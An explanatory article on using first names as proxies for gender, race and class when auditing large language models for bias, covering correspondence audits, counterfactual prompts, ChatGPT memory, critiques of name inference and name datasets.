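# Names as a Proxy for User Identity in Studies of Bias in Large Language Models

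## Why bias studies use names, and how a chatbot comes to know one

A name-based bias audit tests whether a language model treats people differently according to who they seem to be. Researchers send the model the same request many times, changing only a name that suggests a gender, an ethnicity, a class or a culture. A name used this way is a *name proxy* because it stands in for a social attribute that isn't stated in the request. Economists developed the method to study hiring, and academic researchers and AI companies now apply it to chatbots.

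One request in a public collection of chatbot conversations reads "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) put this request to ChatGPT, the chatbot made by their employer OpenAI, under different user names. According to the conference version of the paper (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), 95% of the answers for a user named Anthony suggested engineering projects and 5% suggested projects for small children. Answers for a user named Ashley split almost evenly between the two.

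The Decoder's news report on the research, *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, simplified the example to education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony. In the data, about half of Ashley's answers were also about engineering, so the name changed how likely each reading was. The effect also depended on the wording of the request. When Eloundou and colleagues replaced "5" with "some", both names drew the same mix of answers. A single striking request is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves in general.

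### Fictitious job applicants

The design is older than language models. Economists had trouble measuring racial discrimination in hiring with ordinary survey data, because two workers who look alike to a researcher may look different to an employer, who sees the whole application. Any gap between Black and White workers might reflect something the researcher could not see. Some researchers sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews instead, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about.

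In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used résumés instead of actors. Economists call this method a correspondence audit, and earlier researchers had used it mostly in Britain. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with close to 5,000 fictitious résumés, and recorded which of them brought a phone call or e-mail inviting the applicant to an interview.

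Bertrand and Mullainathan began with real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, altered the schools and employers, and sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. For most advertisements, they picked four résumés that suited the job, two from each pool. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They also assigned the postal addresses at random.

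Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or about 50% in relative terms. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight extra years of work experience would. Any one applicant or employer would have found the gap very hard to see. In 83% of cases nobody got a callback. Employers favoured the White names in 8.4% of cases and the African-American names in 3.5%.

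A stronger résumé also helped applicants with White names more than those with African-American names. For White names, the callback rate was 8.5% with weaker résumés and 10.8% with stronger ones. For African-American names, the rates were 6.2% and 6.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a gap in callbacks to the name on the résumé. Let Y(W) be 1 if a given résumé gets a callback under a White name and 0 if it doesn't, and define Y(B) the same way for an African-American name. The effect of the name on that résumé is Y(W) − Y(B). Nobody can observe this directly, because an employer who has read the résumé as Emily's cannot read it afresh as Lakisha's. But when researchers assign names at random, the two groups of résumés have, on average, the same experience, employment gaps and neighbourhoods, so the difference between their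 callback rates estimates the average of Y(W) − Y(B). Researchers use a significance test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large.

### The same design with a language model

With a language model, this obstacle mostly disappears. A researcher can send a request from Emily in one fresh conversation and the identical request from Lakisha in another. Nothing carries over between the conversations unless a memory feature is on. The two messages are *counterfactual prompts*, which are identical except for the name or other cue under test. The researcher sees both Y(W) and Y(B) for the same request and no longer needs two similar sets of requests.

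A chatbot produces its answers partly at random, so the same prompt under the same name can yield different answers on different tries. Researchers therefore have to compare distributions of answers. Eloundou and colleagues work through the case in which a name has no effect and every user has a 50% chance of either reading of "ece". If a researcher draws one answer for a woman and one for a man, there is a 25% chance that she gets the education projects and he gets the engineering ones, which would look like a stereotype but be due to luck. The reverse result is equally likely. Researchers can only tell a real effect from this noise by sampling repeatedly.

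Counterfactual prompts also work best on the opening message of a conversation. If the first answers differ, a real user might well have written a different second message, so the two conversations are no longer comparable.

Comparing a model's answers for two names can show that they differ, but not which name changed the answer. For that, a researcher needs a *no-name baseline*, the model's answers to the same request when no name is given. Suppose ChatGPT with no name suggested engineering projects 95% of the time. Then "Anthony" would have changed nothing, and the whole difference would come from "Ashley". But it is probably a mistake to treat the baseline as neutral. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, argue that models carry an implicit default user, drawn from the groups that dominate their training data. If so, the answers for a name may match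 the baseline because the name fits that default.

### Whose name it is

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, as in much of the early work on language models, the name belonged to the person being judged. The audit *What's in a Name?* tested how popular models handled queries containing first and last names that suggest race or gender, according to Stanford Law School's *SLS's Julian Nyarko on Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT* (2024). Nghiem and colleagues, whose results Eloundou and colleagues cite, compared the salaries that models recommended for people with different names and found variation of up to 5% across groups. These studies are *third-person audits*, which test how a model judges or describes someone other than the user, such as a job applicant.

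A *first-person audit* tests how the model treats its user. The "ece" example is a first-person audit because Ashley and Anthony are the people asking. Eloundou and colleagues justify the shift to this kind of audit by noting that people use ChatGPT more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. A conversation can also include both the user's name and someone else's. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, varying "Emily" makes it a third-person audit, while varying "Lakisha" makes it a first-person one.

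The outcomes also differ. A hiring decision is a yes or a no and a salary is a number, but advice to a user can vary in tone, detail or ambition without being refused or wrong. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of two users who ask for help negotiating a salary, where one gets assertive tactics and the other gets hedged suggestions. They argue that a model could pass every third-person test and still treat its users unequally in this way. They base this argument on how the two audits are defined and did not run both on the same prompts, but it is enough to show that finding no bias in résumé screening does not establish that a chatbot's advice is unbiased.

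### Why a name rather than some other cue

A *cue* is anything in a prompt from which a model could infer who someone is, such as a name, dialect, earlier conversation or an outright statement like "I go to church". The main finding of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), by Tonneau and colleagues, is that conclusions about a model's personalization and bias can change with the cue used.

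Researchers use names partly because they can change one without changing any other word of the request. This is impossible with dialect, where the wording itself is the cue. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation but decided against it, because membership might convey more than race. Names also let researchers avoid stating race directly, which matters with language models because companies train them to be careful when a user mentions race openly. Abeliuk and colleagues note that some auditors prefer implicit cues because this caution can hide the behaviour they want to measure.

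Eloundou and colleagues cite a survey in which Muslim community members assumed that their name was among the most important reasons a language model might assess them unfairly.

### How the name reaches the chatbot

Names matter for first-person audits mainly if chatbots often know what their users are called. The simplest way for a chatbot to learn a name is from the user's own messages. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) points out that people type their names when they want an e-mail drafted. People also paste in résumés with their names at the top. In a long conversation, a name from many messages ago may still be in the text that the model processes. A name in a pasted document is weak evidence of the user's own name, since people also edit letters for their relatives.

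A chatbot can also carry a name from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's custom instructions let a user write a standing profile, which can include "My name is Ashley." Some chatbots ask for a name outright. Pi, made by Inflection, asks every user for a first name to use in its chats. A memory feature can also store a name that the user mentioned in passing. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote their paper in October 2024, the user's name was the most common single entry in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

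ChatGPT's memory has changed a good deal since that 15% was measured. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's post about the redesign, describes the memory of April 2024 as a list of notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations, mostly in response to strong prompting. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without needing an instruction to remember. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026), published on 4 June 2026, reports that a more capable version began to reach paying users in the United States that day, with free users to follow over the next weeks.

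As of late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT may draw on, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT can remember a name the user provides. If the chat history setting is on, it may also use the account name when that seems relevant, so a user no longer has to mention a name in conversation for ChatGPT to use one.

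The share of chats with a name available is therefore probably higher than 15% today, though OpenAI's 2026 pages on memory give no figure. The best independent evidence concerns the older saved notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. They found no explicit request to remember for 96% of the entries, and a stored name for 63% of the participants. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's 15%, because it is a share of people rather than chats. The volunteers were also regular users with at least 100 conversations each, which gave them more chances to mention a name.

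A researcher who audits ChatGPT through a personal account may give it their own name and history along with the test prompt. OpenAI's temporary chats have an "Unpersonalized" option that turns off memories and custom instructions, so it is the obvious setting for a no-name baseline. A prompt that contains only a name isolates the effect of the name well, but it resembles fewer and fewer real conversations, because a remembered name seldom comes alone. One memory entry that Dash and colleagues quote combines the user's name with a fear of failure over career decisions.

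### A string of letters and a group of people

The main difficulty with this method is that researchers change only a name but usually draw a conclusion about a group of people. Random assignment and counterfactual prompts justify the claim that "Ashley" and "Anthony" get different answers, but not the further claim that women and men do. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged in a footnote that their effects were, technically, about "the racial soundingness of names". They also warned that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that the results do not represent the average African-American applicant, who may have a less distinctive one. A name can also signal several things at once. Abeliuk and colleagues give the Chilean example of María Quispe, which suggests both an ethnicity and a social position. A name conveys a *perceived identity*, the group that a reader or model assigns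 to someone from a cue. This may differ from the user's *self-reported identity*, the group that the person claims, since some men are named Ashley. Critics of name proxies doubt that the gap between the two can be closed at all, and how much it matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

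## Deciding what the name is meant to stand for

Suppose a chatbot gives shorter advice about starting a business when the user's name is Lakisha than when it is Emily. A researcher might draw four different conclusions from this, but one experiment cannot support them all. The most cautious conclusion, about the name as text, is that the length of the answer depends on which name is in the prompt. A conclusion about perceived identity is that the chatbot gives shorter answers to users it takes for Black women. A conclusion about self-reported identity is that Black women who use the chatbot get shorter answers. A conclusion about life experience is that living and working as a Black woman makes good business advice harder to get.

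A claim about the name as text needs the least support. Names differ in length, in how often they occur in a model's training data, and in how the model splits them into tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. Any of these differences could change an answer even if the model associated neither name with a group. A researcher who claims only that the answers differ needs just counterfactual prompts and enough repeated samples.

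A researcher making a claim about perceived identity must also show that the model associates the name with the group. The obvious check is to ask the model. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) reports that most models labelled male and female first names with over 80% accuracy but gender-neutral names with under 40%, and that they did better with English names than with others. But a name may affect a model's responses even when the model will not label it. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model, for the race of almost 18,000 voters in North Carolina. It refused for 21% of them and answered "Unknown" for another 29%. Safety training probably explains some of those refusals, and a model with such training could still give Lakisha and Emily different advice.

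A study has to ask users how they identify before it can make claims about self-reported identity. Swapping names is even less able to capture the effects of life experience. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, notes that someone who suspects an employer of discrimination doesn't usually want to know what would have happened if the candidate had lived her whole life as a person of another race. So much else would have changed that she might never have applied for the job.

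Researchers can easily use one set of names for two of these purposes at once. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a study by Mohammad, who used names to measure both who writes computational linguistics papers and whose papers get cited. Authorship is a question about identity, but citation is partly about perception, because someone choosing what to cite may know only the author's name.

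### The case against reading identity from names

Gautam and colleagues wrote the fullest criticism of name proxies in research on language models. In a later doctoral thesis, *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (2026), Gautam points out that most of this research assumes without question that each name corresponds to one identity and that every name is informative.

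Naming customs vary by place and over time. Most societies give boys and girls different names, but South Indian names often show caste as well, and many Icelanders still take a surname from their father's first name. Andrea and Nicola are boys' names in Italy but girls' names in Germany. Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Gender-neutral names are becoming more popular in the United States and Israel. A list of women's names therefore applies only to a particular country and period.

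People also change their names when they marry, are adopted, or transition to another gender. Settler societies such as Canada and Australia forced Indigenous people to take Western names, and some Chinese professionals choose a Western name for work. In a survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, only half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name picked a gender-neutral one, so a list of gender-neutral names would be a poor stand-in for non-binary users.

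Some names carry little information about the attribute under study. Alex is not specific to one gender in the United States, Black and White American parents choose many of the same names, and many Chinese names no longer indicate gender when written in the Latin alphabet. A researcher sorting people by name has to guess at these or leave them out. Gautam and colleagues illustrate this with the name Miaoran. Suppose a tool rates it as 60% female. If the researcher counts every Miaoran as a woman, about 40% of those labels are wrong, all in the same direction. If the researcher drops the name, the data exclude people with uninformative names, and the remaining sample no longer resembles the population.

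Researchers often drop names they can't classify confidently, which leaves some groups excluded or mislabeled more than others. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial tools, reports that requiring a minimum confidence score reduced errors among the people who still got a label, but disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries. For race, Kozlowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* that a threshold inflates the share of White authors. White Americans outnumber Black Americans, so a surname common in both groups usually belongs mostly to White people, and the Black authors who share it get the wrong label or none.

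Gautam and colleagues also argue that nobody can know the size of these errors without asking people who they are. Self-reports from one population don't transfer to another, so error rates for American academics are a poor guide to error rates for users in India. They conclude that readers should not take name-based results about people seriously unless the researcher has checked them against self-reported data from the same setting.

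### How often the tools are wrong

Lockhart, King and Munsch surveyed authors of social science articles to study how authors' backgrounds relate to what they publish. They needed a survey because some of the attributes they cared about, such as sexuality and disability, had to be self-reported. The survey also asked about gender and race, which gave them an unusually large set of self-reported data, and they compared the answers of 19,924 authors with the output of popular name-based tools. They published the comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 and summarised it in *What's in a Name? The Perils of Using Name-Based Recognition Software*.

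Genderize.io, the most popular tool for inferring gender, misgendered 4.6% of authors overall. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and it was wrong for 43% of Chinese women. Pipal and colleagues, who restate the results, give a range of 43% to 76% for Chinese women across the tools. Every tool misgendered all 139 non-binary respondents.

Race was harder to predict, with overall error rates from 14% to 53% depending on the tool. (Gautam and colleagues give 86% as the highest error rate, but that is the accuracy of the best race tool.) The tools misclassified Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African authors between 55% and 80% of the time, and White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors less than 10% of the time. For Black authors from highly educated families, the error rate was 80%, probably because these families less often choose distinctively Black names. If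 so, a list of distinctive names would represent some classes of Black Americans better than others.

Better software won't remove most of this error, because the information is often not in the name. Lockhart and colleagues judge that the tools are already close to the limit. Pipal and colleagues calculated such a limit for 10,000 Chinese given names, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. A tool that knew the majority gender for every name would still be wrong about one person in five, because men and women share the names. Language models didn't overcome this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 8% of the names and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28%. On the names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, the two did equally well.

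Wrong labels also distort comparisons between groups. Let the true averages for groups A and B be μ(A) and μ(B). Suppose that a fraction *a* of the people labelled A really belong to B, that a fraction *b* of the people labelled B really belong to A, and that the mislabelled people are typical of their true group. The researcher will then observe a gap of

(1 − *a* − *b*) × (μ(A) − μ(B)).

If 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6. Pipal and colleagues found a similar effect in the North Carolina data, which included each voter's self-reported race and party. The share of voters registered as Democrats differed by 53 percentage points between White and Black voters, but assigning each voter a single race based on their name understated this gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool.

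Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Haiku left older Black voters unlabelled especially often, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters overall. As a result, its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years.

Pipal and colleagues did find one method that recovered the registration gap almost exactly. It uses probabilities of race based on surname and address, rather than assigning each person to a race, and models race and party registration together. This is some evidence that names can sometimes support estimates about groups. However, the method assumes that once race and location are known, the name has no further connection with the outcome. A chatbot that reacts to the name itself could easily violate that assumption, since two Black users in the same neighbourhood might get different answers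 because one is called Lakisha and the other Emily.

### Ethical objections

Some objections would remain even if the tools were more accurate. Misgendering harms people's dignity and autonomy, and Gautam and colleagues argue that name-based research misgenders people at scale. They mention public datasets that assign a binary gender to scientists in their own field. These datasets contain wrong labels and list some transgender scientists under names they no longer use, and other researchers keep reusing the data. Tools that infer ethnicity or religion can also endanger people if a government uses them to find members of a persecuted group.

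Non-binary people present a different problem, because a two-category design has no place for them. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (2018) accepts this criticism and agrees that asking people their gender is more accurate and more ethical, but defends automated inference as unavoidable in large studies of historical records. Gautam and colleagues reply that a researcher can always decline to do the study. The defence is also weaker for chatbots, because their users are alive and a company could survey a sample of them.

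Gautam and colleagues also object to applying American racial categories and naming habits in countries where they make no sense. This is insensitive and produces poor measurements. For example, an audit that assigned typical Black and White American names to users in South India would miss caste, which names there often convey.

An audit with invented users avoids part of this, because there is no real person behind the name to misgender. But it can still leave out non-binary people and reinforce the idea that a name determines a person's gender or race.

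### Which uses Gautam and colleagues accept

Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to study what a model associates with a name, for example whether it links Madeleine with kindness or Marius with the pronoun "he". Studying how people perceive names can also be acceptable. They call it only "marginally acceptable" to invent people with supposedly female names and draw broader conclusions about gender bias from how a model handles them. No real person's dignity is at stake, but the design entrenches a crude idea of how names relate to gender. They reject presenting results about real people based only on their names.

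Most first-person audits fall in the marginal category, but the wording of their conclusions can move them into another category. A researcher who reports that a chatbot's answers vary with names that people associate with women is making a claim about associations, which is acceptable on this ranking. If a company sorts its real users by first name and reports how men and women fare, Gautam and colleagues call that use unacceptable, however good the statistics are.

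They also offer questions for a researcher to answer before starting:

- Is the study about names, or about people by way of their names? Which aspects of either matter?
- What are the place, period and culture of the names, the model and the social categories? Who will the work affect?
- Does the question require running names through a language model, or would interviews or case studies answer it better?
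- What harms could follow, and how can the researcher reduce them?
- Does the study describe associations, or endorse them as correct?
- Does the work reinforce existing power relations or change them?
- After all this, is the study still worth doing?

Before auditing a chatbot, a researcher may want to confirm that the model associates each name with the same group as human respondents do. This is a reasonable check on the materials, but a match does not show that the model behaves well, because a model that reproduces people's associations may also reproduce their prejudices.

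### The reply: auditing a perceived user

The main defence of name-based audits is that they don't require knowledge of anyone's true identity. Statisticians and social scientists developed versions of this defence long before chatbots, because they faced the related problem that no experimenter can assign a person a different race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying how others perceive people's traits instead of the traits themselves. An experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant, and the "treatment" has a clear starting point, which is the moment the employer forms that belief.

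The argument is even stronger when the user is invented, because there is no true identity to get wrong. If a chatbot gives Lakisha shorter advice because it associates the name with Black women, that finding holds even if many real Lakishas are not Black. Lockhart and colleagues measured the errors made in inferring real people's identities from their names, and this audit doesn't rely on that inference. Abeliuk and colleagues describe their own work as a test of how a model treats a perceived user.

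A name like María Quispe conveys a mixture of attributes, and using that mixture needs a separate defence. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds wider cultural and institutional cues to it. Abeliuk and colleagues treat the mixture as part of what they are studying, because a real user presents all of it together. Separating the attributes would make an experiment neater but less like actual conversations. On this view, a difference in how a model responds to two names reflects everything the names convey, and a researcher who wants to isolate one attribute needs other cues as well, or statistical controls for things like class, age and rarity.

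Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, similarly describe race itself as a bundle of elements, some of which an experimenter can change. They treat exposure to a racial cue as one way of studying these elements. Focusing on one element makes an experiment more feasible but narrows its conclusion, since the effect of one element is not the effect of race as a whole.

Weinberger thinks both approaches leave something out. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on their résumés in the way names would tend to differ if the applicants' race differed, rather than arbitrarily. Weinberger calls this a signal manipulation and describes it with three variables: a category C, such as race; a signal S, such as a name; and an outcome Y, such as a callback. The experimenter changes S from the value it would usually have under one category to the value it would usually have under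 another, and observes Y. The applicant's race stays the same, or, if the applicant is invented, there is no race to change. The result bears on race only because S reliably tracks C outside the experiment.

Weinberger compares this with selling art. A dealer could test whether authenticity affects a painting's price by offering an original labeled as a forgery, since the dealer can't turn a forgery into an original. The test works because labels in the art market are usually right. If they were often wrong, buyers would ignore them, or their reaction would be poor evidence about authentic paintings.

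Greiner and Rubin's approach lets a researcher ignore whether real Lakishas are Black, but Weinberger's doesn't if the researcher wants to describe the result as racial discrimination. It also matters whether the name conveys the category to whoever makes the decision. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American names in the birth records they used, because survey respondents didn't perceive them that way. When a model makes the decision, the researcher has to establish both things again, because neither birth records nor a survey of people shows what the model associates with a name.

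### How far the reply goes

The reply works for claims about how a model reacts to a name. A company can use invented users to test whether a user's name changes its chatbot's advice, and the result is valid even if names misidentify people. Showing that the model is reacting to the perceived group takes more evidence. Abeliuk and colleagues concede that an audit using only names can't separate a demographic effect from an artefact of the names, and they recommend varying other cues too.

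The reply doesn't cover claims about how members of a group fare. An argument from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, which Weinberger discusses, helps show why. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An experimenter could put a cape on a commoner and watch people step aside. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this would miss what makes someone a Royal and why Royals have their privileges. Weinberger agrees, but says the cape is still a good test of whether people on the pavement treat Royals and commoners differently. Both points apply to a chatbot. A name swap can detect whether it treats users differently, but the experiment doesn't measure the rest of a group's situation.

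Even the average effect of that treatment on the group is hard to recover from an audit. A name can be strong evidence of membership in a group although few members have it. Let Δ be the effect of a distinctive name on the answer, *k* the share of chats in which the chatbot knows the user's name, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the shares of people inside and outside the group who have such a name. If other names have no effect and *k* is the same for everyone, the gap between the groups that arises through names is

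*k* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × Δ.

Suppose, for illustration, that distinctive names lower the chance of a detailed answer by 10 percentage points, and that 20% of the group have such a name, compared with 1% of everyone else. If *k* is 15%, the share OpenAI reported in 2024, the gap between the group and everyone else is 0.15 × 0.19 × 10, or about 0.3 points. The audit would find a large reaction to the name, and users with those names would feel it, but the effect on the group as a whole would be small.

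The total gap could still be much larger than 0.3 points, because the chatbot may respond to dialect or to things users have told it about themselves. It could also be smaller, or reversed. Members of the group may ask different questions and use the answers differently. To measure the total gap, a researcher would have to recruit users, ask how they identify, and compare the answers they get when they make their own requests. Such a study would lose the main advantage of counterfactual prompts, because the requests would no longer be identical.

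## Choosing the names

Claims about perceived identity depend on names conveying the intended group, which researchers have often taken for granted. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 correspondence audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. Researchers reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a 2005 list by Levitt and Dubner in 37.5% of these audits, did not explain their choice in another 10%, and tested how people perceived the names in only 17.5%.

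### The main sources

Some datasets record the demographics of people with a given name, while others record what readers assume about them. For gender, the usual American source is the Social Security Administration's annual list of baby names, divided by sex at birth. For race, *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) counts names on mortgage applications, and *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) counts them in voter registration lists. Both use self-reported race.

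*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) and *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) report surveys that asked people what impressions names gave them. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes a very large hiring experiment that used distinctively Black and white names, and other researchers now use its list of names.

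| Source | What it records | Size | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security baby names | Sex at birth | US births since 1880; names given at least five times in a year | No race; older years incomplete |
| Tzioumis | Self-reported race of mortgage applicants, 2007 and 2010 | 4,250 first names | No sex; 82% of the sample is white and 4% Black |
| Rosenman and colleagues | Self-reported race of voters in six Southern states, 2018 to 2021 | About 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames | No sex; few Asian voters, and few Hispanic voters outside Florida |
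| Elder and Hayes | Perceived race; 26 other traits for some names | 1,000 first names (336 with traits) and 21 surnames | Few surnames |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Perceived race, citizenship, income and education | 600 full names, 44,170 ratings by 4,026 people | No question about gender; only a few dozen different first names |
| Kline and colleagues | Employers' responses to applicants with the names | More than 83,000 applications to 108 employers | Only Black and white, male and female names |

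The Social Security data are weakest for older people. According to Time's *The Social Security Administration's Baby Names Data*, the early figures come from people who later applied for benefits, so anyone who never applied is missing. Birth records also leave out immigrants, whom Tzioumis put at about 13% of the US population. For the gender of names outside the United States, *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, 2022) combined 36 public sources covering more than 150 countries.

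The size of the voter dataset is a little misleading because Rosenman and colleagues pooled seven files from each state, so anyone registered throughout counts seven times. They kept names with at least 25 entries, and 43% of the first names they kept have fewer than 50. Such a name could belong to only four to seven people.

Tzioumis was stricter, requiring at least 30 observations of a name, or 15 if they all fell in the same racial group. Fifteen out of 15 is good evidence of a strong association, because it would happen only one time in twenty if 82% of people with the name belonged to that group. Four out of four would happen just as often if the share were only 47%.

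The surveys suggest that no name conveys race to everyone. In the ratings that Crabtree and colleagues collected, the most reliably recognised names were Thomas Wagner for white (93% of raters), Wei Li for Asian (91%) and Lakisha Jackson for Black (89%). The most recognised Hispanic names reached 87.5%. People identified the intended race of names from their own group 85% of the time, compared with 71% for names from other groups. An online tool, *Validated Names Selection*, helps researchers choose names using these ratings.

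Employers' behavior also supports the list used by Kline and colleagues. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with its Black names than those with its white names, so at least some employers told the two sets apart. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses the same list to audit how ten language models choose between job applicants. But evidence about employers doesn't establish that a model interprets the names in the same way.

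### How Black is a name?

The two datasets on self-reported race often give different probabilities for the same first name. Rosenman and colleagues found that the mortgage data gave considerably higher probabilities that a person with a given name was white, and lower probabilities that the person was Black, than their own data did. They suspect that their figures for Black Americans are slightly too high for the country as a whole and those from the mortgage data too low.

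Bayes' rule explains much of this. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 Black people have a certain first name, compared with 0.1 in every 1,000 white people. Write P(name | Black) for the share of Black people who have the name, and P(Black) for the share of the population that is Black. Counting only these two groups, the share of people with the name who are Black is

P(Black | name) = P(name | Black) × P(Black) / [P(name | Black) × P(Black) + P(name | white) × P(white)].

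If 0.2% of Black people and 0.01% of white people have a certain name, the share of people with that name who are Black depends on the population. Among 100,000 people in a population that is 13% Black and 60% white, 26 Black people and 6 white people have the name, so 81% of those with the name are Black. Among 100,000 people in a population that is 2% Black and 80% white, 4 Black people and 8 white people have it, so only 33% are Black.

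In both populations, a Black person is 20 times as likely as a white person to have the name, and only the racial mix differs. With the mortgage applicants' mix, about 50% of people with the name would be Black, compared with about 87% with the Southern voters' mix. A researcher who accepts only names whose holders are at least 80% Black would reject the name using the mortgage data but keep it using the voter data.

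The ratio of 20 is a better guide to how strongly a name signals race because it doesn't depend on how large each group is. Rosenman and colleagues publish P(name | race) as well as P(race | name), so a researcher can calculate the ratio directly. The two datasets also agree more closely on P(name | race), although common names appear more common in the mortgage data. For example, 2.6% of white people in the mortgage data are named Michael, compared with 1.7% in the voter files.

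Even where 81% of people with the name are Black, 99.8% of the Black population does not have it, so the first figure is very weak evidence about Black people in general.

### Groups, thresholds and numbers

A researcher has to define the groups, including their country and generation, before using any of these lists. The categories in the data may be too broad. Rosenman and colleagues found that people named Nguyen and Patel make up a larger share of Asian Americans in their voter files than in the national census, probably because Vietnamese and Indian Americans make up more of the Asian population in the South. A list of "Asian" surnames from those files would lean towards these two groups. Categories can also differ between sources. People with surnames such as Locklear and Oxendine, which are associated with the Lumbee tribe of North Carolina, often appear as "Other" in census data but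 mostly as white or Black in the voter files.

Researchers must also decide how strongly a name has to be associated with a group. Crabtree and colleagues required at least 90% of a first name's bearers to belong to the intended group for white, Asian and Hispanic names, but accepted 80% for Black names because fewer names are distinctively Black. Unequal thresholds can make the signal weaker for one group than for another. If a model then seems to react less to that group, the choice of names may be the reason.

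Neither of the datasets on self-reported race records sex, so a researcher who wants names for Black women or white men has to combine sources. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues combined race scores from Tzioumis, Rosenman and colleagues, and Elder and Hayes with gender shares from Social Security data. They kept the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender in each of the three race sources. Combining the data this way means assuming that a name's gender split is the same for every race. That is reasonable when nearly everyone with the name belongs to one race, but less so for names that several groups share.

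Choosing the names most strongly associated with a group can select names that are not typical of it. The white men's names that Tonneau and colleagues drew from the voter files include Avrohom, Binyomin and Yitzchok, used mainly by Orthodox Jews, and the Polish names Kacper and Patryk. Those from the mortgage data include Athanasios, Shlomo and "Micahel", presumably a misspelling of Michael. These names rank highly because hardly anyone of another race has them, but comparing them with Black names also means comparing religions and national origins. The Black names from the voter files similarly mix African-American names such as Jamarcus with West African ones such as Mamadou.

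The names from the perception survey, such as Bill, Karen, Tyrone and Latoya, are more familiar. But the list of Black women's names includes Leticia and Mayra, which many readers would think are Hispanic. A researcher should read the whole list before using it, and requiring a minimum number of people with each name would remove many of the odd entries.

There is no standard number of names to use. Crabtree and colleagues advise using several for each group, because an effect found with a single name may be specific to that name. Elder and Hayes found that the traits people associate with first names vary widely even within the same race and gender. In a survey of 636 full names, Gaddis (2023) found that names can suggest class. They can also suggest age, the subject of Johfre's *What Age Is in a Name?* (2020). Names may also differ in how a model splits them into tokens. The more such differences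 matter, the more names an audit needs, and collecting more answers for the same few names doesn't make up for a short list.

### Distinctive or common names

A distinctive name is strong evidence that someone belongs to a group, but few members of the group have it. In the Bayes example, 0.2% of Black people have the name, so 50 equally common names would cover 10%. Real lists of the most distinctive names probably cover less, since many of those names are rare.

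Even a complete list of distinctively Black names would leave out most Black Americans. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State from 1994 to 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Black mothers used 15 names more than 3,000 times each, and only one of them, Isaiah, was more common among Black mothers than white mothers. The others included Anthony, Ashley, Joshua and Kayla. Some names that researchers have used to signal Black applicants are not very distinctive. In the New York records, only 56% of girls named Keisha had Black mothers, compared with 84% of those named Latoya.

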